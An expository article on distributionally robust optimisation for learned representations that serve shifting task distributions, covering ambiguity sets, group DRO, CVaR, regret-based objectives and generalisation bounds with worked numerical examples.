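# Distributionally robust optimisation for representations that must serve a changing distribution of tasks

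## Learned representations and the tasks they will meet later

Machine-learning developers usually train one large network on a broad mix of data, keep the part that turns raw input into a useful numerical representation, and reuse that part on later problems. The mix of later problems usually differs from the training mix, and a network with a good average score over its training problems can do badly on some of the later ones. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of training methods that address this by minimising the worst expected loss over a stated set of possible distributions instead of the average loss.

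### Representation and head

A *representation* is a function that turns raw input, such as the pixels of an image or the sound of a song, into a list of numbers called features. In a neural network, it is usually the lower layers. A *head* is a small predictor that turns the features into an answer to one particular problem. If h is the representation and f is the head, the prediction for an input x is f(h(x)). Many heads can share one h.

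A representation and the head trained on it can differ enormously in size. DINOv3, an image model from Meta, has 7 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from 1.7 billion images without human labels. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a head that classifies chest X-rays from DINOv3's features with about 2.1 million trainable parameters, or roughly one for every 3,300 in the network underneath. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, reported leading results in object detection and image segmentation with the representation *frozen*, meaning that they kept its weights fixed and trained only the parts added on top. A single pass through the large network can then serve several tasks, which saves a lot of computation.

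Training a representation once saves computation, and it also helps when data is scarce. *Minimax Multi-Task Learning and a Generalized Loss-Compositional Paradigm for MTL* (Mehta, Lee and Gray, 2012) gives an example of the second reason. A company predicts how many stars, out of five, each of its users would give a song. It has limited data on each user, so it pools everybody's ratings to learn a shared representation and then fits a small separate predictor for each person. Later it must answer requests from those same users in proportions it cannot be sure of, and it must also serve new users who have rated only a few songs. The company therefore has to fix the representation before it knows all the users it will serve.

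In this example each user is a *task*: a prediction problem, given by a distribution of inputs and correct outputs (songs and that user's ratings) together with a loss that measures error. The *task distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the different tasks come up. *Average training*, also known as empirical risk minimisation, picks the representation and heads that make the mean loss over the training tasks as small as possible:

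average loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n

where Lᵢ is the loss on user i with that user's own head. The company could also weight users by how many ratings they have given. Either way it commits itself to one distribution over users, and Mehta and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that later requests will follow the same distribution. They see other problems too. A company may prefer a guaranteed minimum of accuracy for everyone to a slightly better mean, because users with terrible recommendations complain and leave. And a low mean can come at the expense of a few people, which is unfair to them.

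Real music services work in much this way. *Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (Fazelnia, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Spotify that condenses each of more than 600 million users into 120 numbers. Separate teams feed those numbers into their own models, which do jobs such as estimating whether a user will follow an artist or ranking items on a page. Here the user is the input, and the tasks are the jobs of the downstream models. Spotify retrains the representation only once every few months, so anything it leaves out stays missing at least until the next retraining. The engineers trained it to reconstruct a user's whole profile instead of predicting the next song, hoping it would suit tasks they had not thought of. But the reconstruction loss is still a mean over users, so unusual listeners have little influence on what the 120 numbers hold. The same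 arrangement exists for songs. *Adopting State-of-the-Art Pretrained Audio Representations for Music Recommender Systems* (2026) compares frozen audio networks, each with a small trainable network on top. This approach is attractive for new releases, which have no listening history yet.

### Baxter's environment of tasks

Why should features learned from present users suit people the company has never met? Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, gave an answer by treating tasks the way statisticians treat data points. The learner sits in an *environment*, which consists of all possible tasks and a probability distribution Q over them. Nobody knows Q. The learner draws n tasks from it and then m examples of each task. For the company, n users turn up at random from the population and each of them rates m songs. The quality of a representation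 h is its expected loss on a newly drawn task, given the best head for that task:

R(h) = mean, over tasks P drawn from Q, of the lowest loss that any head f can reach on P with predictions f(h(x))

The learner cannot compute R(h) without knowing Q, so it minimises the same quantity over the n tasks it has, which is average training again. Baxter proved that with enough tasks, and enough examples of each, the average over the sample comes close to the true R(h) for every candidate representation at once. For a neural network representation with W weights and k output features, the number of training tasks the bound requires grows in proportion to W. The number of examples per task grows like k + W/n, because all n tasks help to fit the same features. A new task needs only about k examples, since only its head remains to fit. Leaving aside constants and the terms for accuracy, W = 10,000 and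 k = 10 give 1,010 examples per task with ten tasks, and 20 with a thousand.

For a network with billions of weights, the bound would require billions of tasks, so it does not explain why DINOv3 works. Small early experiments did support the idea. In one that Baxter recounts, he and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity between images on 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

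The guarantee covers new tasks only if they come from the same Q as the training tasks, and it covers only their average loss. Baxter warned that a low average does not exclude "really bad performance on some tasks".

Researchers use several overlapping names for this kind of training. In *multi-task learning*, the tasks are fixed and the model is tested on new examples of them, as when the company's present users rate more songs. In *learning to learn*, which is Baxter's setting, the model is tested on newly drawn tasks, such as new users. Mehta and colleagues remark that researchers typically train the same way for both and that only the test differs.

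In *meta-learning*, the model usually practises adapting to new tasks during training. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) describe a scheme in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* in which the algorithm adapts the model to a training task with a few examples, measures the loss on other examples of that task, and adjusts the shared part so that the next adaptation goes better. The company would treat a present user as new by hiding most of that person's ratings. *Pretraining followed by fine-tuning* does not include this practice. Developers train on one large source, often with an artificial objective that needs no labels, then continue training on the target task. Fine-tuning may change the representation as well as the head. Hoppmann and Scholz acknowledge that the distinction from meta-learning has become less clear now that developers pretrain a model on several tasks at once.

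### Two kinds of task shift

A *task shift* is a difference between the task distribution in training and the later task distribution. The proportions of known tasks can change, or tasks can appear that never occurred in training, and the company's position is quite different in the two cases.

Suppose the proportions change because dance-music fans start using the service twice as much. The tasks are the same as before, each user already has a head, and the loss on each user stays the same, so only the weights in the average change. A company that has recorded every user's loss could calculate the new average from those records alone, and even the worst average that any change of proportions could produce. If instead someone joins whose taste resembles nobody's in the training data, the company has no recorded loss to reweight and must fit a head for that person before it can measure the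 loss.

Both kinds of shift cause problems in practice. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) observed that meta-learned policies often work only on the exact task distribution they were trained on. In *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) particularly blamed hand-designed training distributions that miss critical cases. A shift can also change how methods rank against each other. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (2021) used image-recognition benchmarks to build a series of task distributions that moved step by step from the training tasks towards the test tasks. The ranking of methods mostly held close to the training distribution but could change further out, and it was hard to predict where without any test tasks.

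Statisticians also sort shifts by which part of the data changes. The inputs alone may shift, as when everyone starts playing a new genre but would rate any given song as before. Or the relation between input and output may shift, so that the same songs get different ratings. Either kind of shift can come from new proportions of existing tasks or from new tasks. Suppose one group of users rates a song 5 and another rates it 1. With a 90 to 10 mix of the groups, its average rating is 4.6, and with an even mix it is 3. The relation between song and rating has changed in the pooled data, although no user has changed their mind. If the two groups had the same taste but played different songs, the same change of mix would shift only the inputs. A new user may differ from the old ones in listening habits, in taste or in both.

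Much of the theory deals with only part of this. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, assume that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs and differ only in the relation between input and output. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) defines task-level shift as a change in the mechanism that generates the data. Real listeners differ in what they play as well as in what they like. Still, the emphasis on the relation makes sense if every task gets its own head, because a new head can fit a changed relation as long as the representation still carries the features that the relation depends on.

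### How a low average hides a failing task

That proviso can fail without the average showing it. Suppose songs vary in two independent ways, tempo and the prominence of the vocals, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Fifty users care only about tempo, and each user's rating, measured from their own average, equals the tempo score. Five users care only about vocals in the same way. (Mehta and colleagues used this 50 to 5 split in a synthetic problem with different tasks.) The representation is one number per song, a weighted sum of tempo and vocals, and each user's head multiplies that number by a constant. Loss is squared error, so always predicting the user's average rating gives a loss of 1.

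| Number kept for each song | Loss, tempo listeners | Loss, vocals listeners | Average at 50 : 5 | Average at 5 : 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Vocals | 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Equal blend | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training on average loss produces a representation that keeps only tempo. Its average loss of 0.09 looks excellent, but the product is worthless to five people. More ratings from them would not help, because no head can recover the vocals from a number that holds only tempo. If the proportions of users were reversed, the average loss would rise tenfold even though no prediction had changed. DRO over mixtures of these users would choose the blend of tempo and vocals, whose average loss on the original mix is more than five times that of the tempo representation.

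Baxter's bound on bad tasks allows this outcome. If we ignore sampling error, the share of tasks with a loss of at least γ can be as large as R(h)/γ. With R(h) = 0.09 and γ = 1, that is 9% of tasks, or five users in 55. Mehta and colleagues later proved a tighter bound for the case where the worst training loss is low, not only the mean.

Large representations still fail unevenly, although the conflict in the example arises only because the representation is so small. With two numbers per song, both groups would have a loss of 0 and DRO would have nothing to improve. The largest DINOv3 has 4,096 features, so it may lose nothing important. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, found uneven results when they tested three smaller versions of the model on medical images. Its features, though learned from ordinary photographs, beat some specialised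 medical models on several tasks, but their performance degraded on microscope slides of whole tissue sections, electron microscopy and PET scans. Larger versions were not reliably better.

These failures may have a different cause from the one in the table. There, the five vocals listeners were in the training data but were outnumbered by the other fifty. Without them, nothing in the data would indicate that vocals matter. Tripuraneni and colleagues make the general point that if no training task depends on some component of the representation, the learner cannot tell the right version of that component from a spurious one, and transfer to a task that needs it will fail. The distinction matters for DRO because giving more weight to the worst-served training tasks can recover a feature that only a minority of them need, but if all the training users are tempo listeners, every reweighting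 still favours tempo. Liu and colleagues' results do not show which of the two happened with DINOv3, though for electron microscopy it seems more likely that training on photographs never required the relevant features.

Fine-tuning can undo some of the harm. *Foreseeing the Invisible* (2026) describes a system that fills in the missing parts of fossil leaves. With DINOv3 frozen, the system completed every leaf to a generic rounded outline. Once the whole network could train, at a small learning rate, it recovered the margins of individual specimens within a few epochs (passes through the training data). A feature missing from the frozen output may therefore take little training to recover, for someone with the data and permission to retrain. The music company's new user has too few ratings for this and no permission to change a shared representation that dozens of other models rely on.

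Developers can also respond to task shift without optimising for a worst case. They can train on more varied tasks, though in *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) the similarity of training tasks to test tasks mattered more than variety alone. They can look for features that stay predictive across environments, on the reasoning that causal relations should hold where mere correlations break. They can also adapt after the shift. Ajay and colleagues trained a set of policies for different degrees of shift and chose among them once the new tasks arrived. DRO changes the training objective, and can use the same tasks and network as training that minimises average loss.

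## How distributionally robust optimisation works over tasks

Suppose there are n training tasks and task i makes up a share pᵢ of the training mix. Write Lᵢ(h) for the loss on task i when the representation h has the best head for that task. If the tasks later turn up in proportions q₁, …, qₙ, the expected loss is q₁L₁(h) + … + qₙLₙ(h). DRO looks for the representation that solves

minimise over h: the largest value, over all q in the ambiguity set, of q₁L₁(h) + … + qₙLₙ(h)

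The *ambiguity set* contains the task distributions that the developer wants to guard against. If it contains only the training mix p, the problem reduces to average training. Adding distributions to the set can raise the worst-case loss but never lower it.

Each head affects only its own task's loss, so the best head for a task doesn't depend on the task proportions, and only the shared part involves trade-offs between tasks.

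The idea goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which recommends the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the first distributional version to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much a newspaper seller should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Allen Soyster dropped probabilities and guarded against every value in a set. This approach, which became known as robust optimisation, can be overly cautious because it treats far-fetched values like any others. DRO keeps the probabilities but lets them vary within limits.

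### Ambiguity sets and the shifts they admit

The largest set that involves only known tasks contains every mixture of them, with non-negative proportions that add up to 1. DRO with this set is called *group DRO*. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the task losses, so it is highest when the mixture consists entirely of the task with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore minimises the highest Lᵢ(h). Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) use this equivalence for meta-learning in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*. They train a starting point from which a network adapts to each task in one gradient step, and they minimise the highest loss after that step.

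Group DRO covers every change in the proportions of known tasks, even one that leaves the music company's five vocals listeners as its only customers. The training proportions do not appear in the objective, so a task that makes up a millionth of the training mix counts as much as the most common one. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, object that this can be highly conservative when the worst task almost never occurs. The result also depends on how the developer divides the data into tasks. In their handwriting experiments, Collins and colleagues treat each alphabet as one task, although an alphabet yields many small classification problems. This keeps the number of tasks manageable, but the alphabet's average can hide a failure on a few of those problems.

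*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) limits how much any one task can grow. At level α it is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of the training mix. It is also the worst case over all q with qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α for every task, so at α = 0.2 no task can become more than five times as common as it was in training. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe these distributions as the subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the original population. They work with single examples, but the mathematics is the same if each task's loss takes the place of an example's loss. CVaR has a *dual* formula, which replaces the search for the worst distribution with a search for one number:

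CVaR at level α = the minimum over η of η + (1/α) × Σ pᵢ max(Lᵢ(h) − η, 0)

The best η is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction. Tasks with losses below it add nothing to the sum, and the excess loss of the others counts 1/α times. Since the formula is itself a minimum, the developer can minimise over η and h together. With α = 1 this is average training, and with α small enough it is group DRO. (In the meta-learning version of Wang, Lv and colleagues, α is the share of tasks left out, so their 0.8 is 0.2 here.)

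A *Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball* sets a budget for the total change instead of a cap on each task. The KL divergence of q from p is Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero when the two are equal, and the ball of radius r contains every q with a divergence of at most r. One rare task may grow enormously if the budget allows. The duality theorem that Kuhn and colleagues prove for such sets gives

worst expected loss = the minimum over λ > 0 of λr + λ log Σ pᵢ exp(Lᵢ(h)/λ)

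The worst distribution weights each task i in proportion to pᵢ exp(Lᵢ(h)/λ). The weights stay close to the training proportions pᵢ when λ is large and concentrate on the tasks with the highest losses when it is small. A larger radius leads to a smaller λ, and some methods set λ directly instead of choosing a radius.

The *chi-squared ball* measures the change by Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ. Here the worst case has a particularly simple bound:

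worst expected loss ≤ mean loss + √r × standard deviation of the losses

The mean and standard deviation are taken across tasks in the training mix p. Moving from p to another mix q changes the expected loss by Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)(Lᵢ − mean), which the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits to √r times the standard deviation. The bound is exact as long as the weights pᵢ(1 + √r (Lᵢ − mean)/standard deviation) are all non-negative, which holds for small radii. Protecting against a small chi-squared shift therefore amounts to penalising uneven performance across tasks. Duchi and Namkoong include a factor of ½ in their definition of the divergence, so a radius of 0.5 in their paper is a radius of 1 here.

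CVaR and the KL and chi-squared balls all allow limited changes in the proportions of known tasks, but none allows a new task, because a task with pᵢ = 0 must keep qᵢ = 0. A ball based on total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the proportions, can allow new tasks. Kuhn and colleagues show that within a radius r, the worst-case distribution moves a share r of the probability from the cases with the lowest loss to the one with the highest possible loss, even if that case never appeared in the data. This is hard to apply to tasks because nobody can measure the highest loss among all the tasks that might arrive.

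A *Wasserstein ball* admits new tasks in a more controlled way. It contains every distribution that can be reached from the training distribution by moving probability between tasks, as long as the amounts moved, each multiplied by the distance between the tasks, add up to at most r. The worst case can include tasks that never occurred in training, provided they are close to tasks that did. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats Wasserstein and divergence balls as the two canonical kinds of ambiguity set.

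The developer must supply the distance, which is often difficult for tasks. In one experiment by Collins and colleagues, each task is to fit a sine wave with a certain amplitude, so the difference in amplitude would be a natural choice. But two music listeners might be close in tempo preference and far apart in their taste for vocals, and the developer has to decide which matters more. There is no obvious distance between translating a sentence and solving an equation. The developer also needs a way to work out the loss on a task for which it has no data. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, the worst case is at most the mean loss plus K × r, but K depends on the representation and is rarely known. Duchi and Namkoong add that Wasserstein problems have tractable forms only under restrictive conditions.

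### A choice between two representations

The following example shows how much the ambiguity set matters. A developer can choose between representations A and B for three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training mix | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Loss with A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Loss with B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

On the training mix, A has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.21. B's average loss is 0.33, so minimising the average loss selects A.

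Under CVaR at α = 0.5, each task's share can at most double. The worst mix therefore gives task 3 its limit of 0.2 and task 2 its limit of 0.6, and leaves 0.2 for task 1. The loss is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.32 for A and 0.36 for B, so A is still better. At α = 0.2, the limit for task 3 rises to 0.5, and task 2 can take the other half. A's loss is then 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55, which is higher than B's 0.40. The dual formula with η = 0.20 gives the same loss for A, 0.20 + 5 × 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.55.

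| Ambiguity set | Worst expected loss, A | Worst expected loss, B | DRO picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix only | 0.21 | 0.33 | A |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.36 | A |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | B |
| KL ball, r = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | A |
| KL ball, r = 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.36 | B |
| Chi-squared ball, r = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.34 | A |
| Chi-squared ball, r = 1 | 0.44 | 0.38 | B |
| All mixtures | 0.90 | 0.45 | B |

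The choice flips at α = 0.4 for CVaR, at a radius of about 0.14 for the KL ball and at about 0.41 for the chi-squared ball. The tasks, the data and the two candidates are the same in every row, so the radius (or α for CVaR) determines which representation the developer chooses.

Whether B is the better choice depends on how the task mix changes. If the mix stays the same, B's average loss is 0.12 higher than A's. If task 3 grows while the other two tasks keep their two-to-one ratio, B does better only after task 3's share rises from 10% to about 29%. A developer who thinks such a rise is unlikely should prefer A, even though its worst-case loss is twice as high.

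There is no general method for choosing the radius, which Duchi and Namkoong call an important open question. They suggest two heuristics. One is to sort the training examples by outcome into five groups, train with several radii, and keep the model with the lowest held-out loss on its worst group. The other is to tune the radius on a small extra dataset from a subpopulation on which the model is likely to do badly. The equivalent for tasks would be to hold out some unusual tasks and tune on those, though this helps only if they resemble the tasks that the eventual shift brings.

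Some statisticians use DRO to allow for sampling error, in which case the radius should shrink as data accumulates. But a radius meant to cover a real change in the task distribution should stay fixed, because more data from the old distribution does not prevent the change.

### The training loop

Group DRO changes the network's parameters to lower the weighted loss and changes the task weights to raise it. This is a form of *gradient descent-ascent*, and a typical loop runs as follows.

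1. Give each of the n tasks a weight of 1/n.
2. Draw a batch of tasks. For each one, fit the head on some examples and measure the loss on others.
3. Raise the weights of the tasks with high losses, and adjust the rest so that the weights still add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the shared parameters to lower the weighted loss.
5. Return to step 2.

There are two common versions of step 3. The *exponential update* multiplies each weight by exp(s × loss), where s is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The *projected-gradient update* adds s × loss to each weight and then moves to the nearest set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. With the losses of representation A, equal starting weights and s = 1, which is far larger than anyone would use in practice, the exponential update gives weights of 0.23, 0.26 and 0.51, and the projected update gives 0.03, 0.13 and 0.83.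 If the losses stayed the same for another round, the projected update would put all the weight on task 3, while the exponential update would leave about 0.31 on the other two combined.

In practice the losses change. As task 3 gains weight, step 4 improves the representation for task 3 and usually makes it somewhat worse for the other tasks. If the process settles, the tasks that still have positive weight all have the same loss, and no other task has a higher one.

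Other ambiguity sets need a different step 3. For CVaR, Wang, Lv and colleagues estimate the threshold η from the losses in the current batch and train only on the tasks whose losses exceed it. With 20 tasks in a batch and α = 0.2, they train on the four with the highest losses. This is easy to implement, but *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) points out that the original work did not define what counts as a solution or analyse how well the method generalises on the worst tasks. The 2024 paper recasts the procedure as a max-min problem to fill these gaps. For divergence balls, Duchi and Namkoong calculate the exact worst-case weights at every step with a fast bisection search.

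Computing the weights adds little work. In the method of Collins and colleagues, the projection takes on the order of n log n operations, which is trivial next to the computation needed to differentiate through each task's adaptation step. Data can be a bigger constraint. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) first analyses a version with exponential weights that draws one example from each of m distributions at every step. It then gives a version that draws a single example per step, using an algorithm for choosing among options when only the chosen option's result is visible. The second version takes more steps but needs about the same total number of examples.

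### Convergence

There are good convergence guarantees when each task's loss is a convex function of the parameters, which rules out poor local minima. Collins and colleagues prove that their loop comes within ε of the best worst-case loss after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², the best possible rate for such problems. Zhang and colleagues show that when each step uses all m distributions, the error after T steps is of order √(log m / T). Reaching error ε therefore takes on the order of m log m / ε² examples, and every method needs at least a constant times m/ε². The bound from an earlier analysis of group DRO was larger by a factor of m.

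Representation learning is not convex. Even if the representation and the head are both linear, the prediction depends on the product of their parameters, and the loss is generally not convex in the two together. The available guarantees so far as this case goes concern *stationary points*, where the gradient is close to zero but the representation may still be poor. Collins and colleagues prove that their method reaches a point where the gradient is at most ε and the task weights are within δ of the worst case, after a number of gradient evaluations of order 1/ε⁵ or 1/δ⁵, whichever is larger. Halving both errors multiplies that bound by 32, compared with 4 in the convex case.

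More recently, Yang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *From Dual Tracking to Clipping*, reduced the number of samples needed for a related problem from order 1/ε⁸ to 1/ε⁴ by limiting the size of the gradients during training. Their setting can include a shared representation with a head for each task. But their ambiguity sets contain shifts in the examples within each task, and their goal is a trade-off at which no small step improves every task at once, so the result does not carry over directly to a worst case over the mix of tasks. For large networks, whether the loop finds a good representation is mostly an empirical question.

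### Noisy tasks and regret

Group DRO has a more basic weakness that better optimisation would not fix. Some tasks have *irreducible noise*, meaning variation in the outputs that no function of the inputs can predict. Suppose the example gains a fourth task, a user who rates songs at random, and that its loss is 1.00 with every representation. The highest loss is now 1.00 whichever representation the developer picks, so group DRO no longer favours B. In the training loop, the random user's weight keeps growing because the loss never falls, and the gradient steps go to a task that cannot improve. If A had a loss of 0.99 on this task, group DRO would choose A because its highest loss would be 0.01 lower, even though its loss on task 3 is 0.90.

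*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a similar example with real noise. The task is to estimate a mean under squared error, and the estimate must be either 0.3 or 0.6. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1. The estimate 0.3 has a loss of 0.04 on the constant and 0.29 on the coin, while 0.6 has a loss of 0.25 on the constant and 0.26 on the coin. DRO picks 0.6 because its worst-case loss is 0.26 rather than 0.29, although 0.25 of the loss on the coin is noise that no estimate could remove. Compared with 0.3, this choice reduces the loss on the coin by 0.03 but increases the loss on the constant by 0.21.

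They propose minimising the largest *regret* instead. Regret is the loss minus the lowest loss attainable on the same task, so unavoidable noise cancels out. Here the largest regret is 0.03 for the estimate 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so the method picks 0.3. In the four-task example, if A and B are the only candidates and the random user's loss is 1.00 with both, A has regrets of 0, 0, 0.45 and 0, and B has regrets of 0.20, 0.15, 0 and 0. The method therefore picks B, as group DRO did before the random user was added. The only change to the training loop is to use regret instead of loss when updating the weights.

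The lowest attainable loss is difficult to find. Agarwal and Zhang fit a separate best model for each distribution, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of distributions. That is practical for ten tasks but not for 600 million users. The estimates are also poor for tasks with few examples, which are the tasks that most need a shared representation. Zhang and colleagues mention the more general option of subtracting some other calibration term from each loss. A rough guess at the noise level would take less computation, but an error in the guess would shift weight towards the wrong tasks.

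Minimising regret can also lead to a worse choice than minimising loss, as Agarwal and Zhang show with a second example. Model A has a loss of 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.9 on the second. Model B has a loss very slightly above 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. A third model has zero loss on the first distribution, so the regrets of A and B there equal their losses. Minimising the largest regret selects A, because its regret on the first distribution is slightly smaller. DRO selects B, which is nearly as good on the first distribution and far better on the second. Regret is the safer measure when tasks differ mainly in noise, but the raw loss may be the right thing to minimise if the harm to users depends on the total error, whatever its cause.

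A developer can also minimise the average loss of the k worst distributions instead of the single worst loss, as Zhang and colleagues do. This is CVaR with equal training proportions and α = k/m, so no task can take more than 1/k of the weight. With k = 2, the two worst losses in the four-task example average 0.95 for A and about 0.73 for B, so the method picks B without any estimate of the noise. This takes much less computation than regret, but it gives a weaker guarantee for the worst task, whose loss can be up to k times the minimised average. The random user also still takes up half of the weight. With a second such user, k = 2 would leave A and B tied at 1.00 again. To be safe, k has to exceed the number of hopelessly noisy tasks, which a developer seldom knows in advance.

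## Theory: guarantees for tasks not seen in training

DRO lowers the loss on tasks the developer has data for. The music company also wants to know what loss to expect for the next person who signs up. Several theorems bound the loss on such a new task, and they differ mainly in how the new task must be related to the training tasks.

### What a low worst loss implies about new tasks

In Baxter's environment, the training tasks and the new task are independent draws from one distribution. By Markov's inequality, the share of tasks with a loss of at least γ is at most the mean loss divided by γ. More training tasks make the estimate of the mean more precise but do not lower this limit. The mean alone gives no tighter limit. For example, if a tenth of the tasks have a loss of 0.5 and the rest have 0, the mean is 0.05 and the limit at γ = 0.5 is 10%, which is the actual share.

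Mehta and colleagues use the worst training loss to obtain a bound that falls as the number of training tasks grows. If a representation fixed in advance has a loss above γ on a share ε of the tasks in the environment, the chance that its loss is at most γ on all T training tasks is (1 − ε)^T, which is at most e^(−εT). With ε = 10% and T = 100, this would happen in only about one in 38,000 draws of the training tasks.

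The learner chooses among C candidates, so a bad one has more chances to get through by luck. The probability that any bad candidate passes is at most C × (1 − ε)^T, or 2.7% for 1,000 candidates in the same example. Setting the slightly looser limit C × e^(−εT) equal to δ/2 and solving for ε gives log(2C/δ)/T. The developer learns γ only after training, however, so the argument must hold for every γ on a grid with steps of 1/T. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the grid has T + 1 points, and the result is

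chance that a new task's loss exceeds γ + slack ≤ (log(2C/δ) + log(T + 1)) / T

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training tasks. For C = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 15.2 at T = 100 and 17.5 at T = 1,000. The chance of failure is therefore at most about 15% with 100 training tasks and 1.8% with 1,000.

The slack covers the difference between the loss on a task's m examples and its true expected loss. It includes 1/T, a term for the flexibility of the heads, and √(8 log(4/δ)/m). At δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.59 for 100 examples per task and drops below 0.1 only with more than 3,500. For a new user with 20 ratings it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so the theorem gives no useful limit on how badly the company will predict that user's other ratings. The new task's own examples may also be unrepresentative, with a probability of up to δ/2, and strictly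 this 2.5% should be added to the 1.8%. Reducing that probability from 2.5% to 0.05% would make the square-root term about 38% larger.

The restriction to a finite set of candidates is less serious in principle, because a computer can store only finitely many networks. But with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each, log C is about 222,000, so the bound falls below 100% only with more than about 222,000 tasks. Like Baxter's bound, it cannot explain why networks with billions of weights transfer well.

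The guarantee depends on the losses reached in training, not on the method, so minimising the average loss also provides it if every training task ends up below γ. DRO directly minimises this γ. Users who rate at random undermine this result too, and a larger T makes it more likely that the training set includes one, which pushes γ up to 1. Mehta and colleagues propose a relaxed objective that tolerates a few hard tasks, but their theorem does not cover it. A similar argument works if a few tasks exceed γ. If 20 out of 1,000 do, a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a count falls far below its expected value, gives a failure probability of about 6% instead of 1.8%.

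*Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) still assumes that observed and future tasks are drawn independently from one environment. Its bounds are on expected loss, and they too become much tighter when the training loss is small.

### When the task distribution shifts

The 1/T theorem assumes that the new task comes from the same environment, so by itself it offers no protection against task shift. It extends easily to shifts in which no task becomes more than 1/α times as likely as it was, the same restriction that underlies CVaR. The tasks on which the representation fails had a total probability of at most 1.8% before the shift, so at α = 0.2 the failure probability is at most about 9%. Keeping it below 5% takes about 1,800 training tasks. With only 100 tasks, the limit rises from 15% to 76%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

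Other ambiguity sets work the same way. Within a KL ball of radius 0.1, a failure probability of 1.8% can rise to about 10%. These are worst cases, in which the shift favours exactly the tasks that the representation handles badly. If the shift is unrelated to the failures, their probability does not change. Neither calculation covers tasks that had probability zero in the old environment.

A failure probability also leaves open how bad the failures are. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* bounds CVaR itself, the expected loss over the worst fraction α of tasks. The developer adds up the losses of the tasks in the tail and divides by αT. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

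true tail loss ≤ measured tail loss + √(2((1 − α)/α + V) log(1/δ)/T) + 2 log(1/δ)/(3αT)

where V is the variance of the losses within the tail and cannot exceed ¼. With 1,000 tasks, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to at most 0.17. A measured tail loss of 0.30 could therefore mean a true one of up to 0.47. The same formula with α = 1, which covers the mean loss, adds only 0.04. Tail losses are harder to estimate because only a fifth of the tasks provide information about them.

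This formula is a step in the paper's proof. The theorem as printed has an extra term, (1 − α)/α, that does not shrink with more tasks. At α = 0.2 it equals 4, which is four times the largest possible loss. The term appears because the printed version divides the sum of the tail losses by T instead of αT. Neither version has a term for the number of candidate representations, so strictly, the bound applies only to a representation fixed before the tasks were drawn. A developer can use it on held-out tasks, but using it on the training tasks would underestimate the tail loss.

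### New tasks that are mixtures of old ones

Collins and colleagues need no environment at all. Their theorem covers any new task in the *convex hull* of the n training tasks, meaning that its data distribution is a mixture of theirs with weights a₁, …, aₙ that add up to 1. The expected loss on the new task then cannot exceed the largest expected loss on a training task. Allowing for sampling error,

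loss on the new task ≤ worst training loss + Σ aᵢ (2Rᵢ + B √(log(n/δ)/(2mᵢ)))

Here B is the largest possible loss, mᵢ is the number of small learning problems seen from task i, and Rᵢ is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the model could fit noise in those problems. With 25 tasks, 1,000 problems from each, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term adds about 0.06. The theorem covers the parameters that exactly minimise the worst training loss, which training provably finds only in the convex case. But the same argument applies to any other parameters if their own worst training loss replaces the optimal one.

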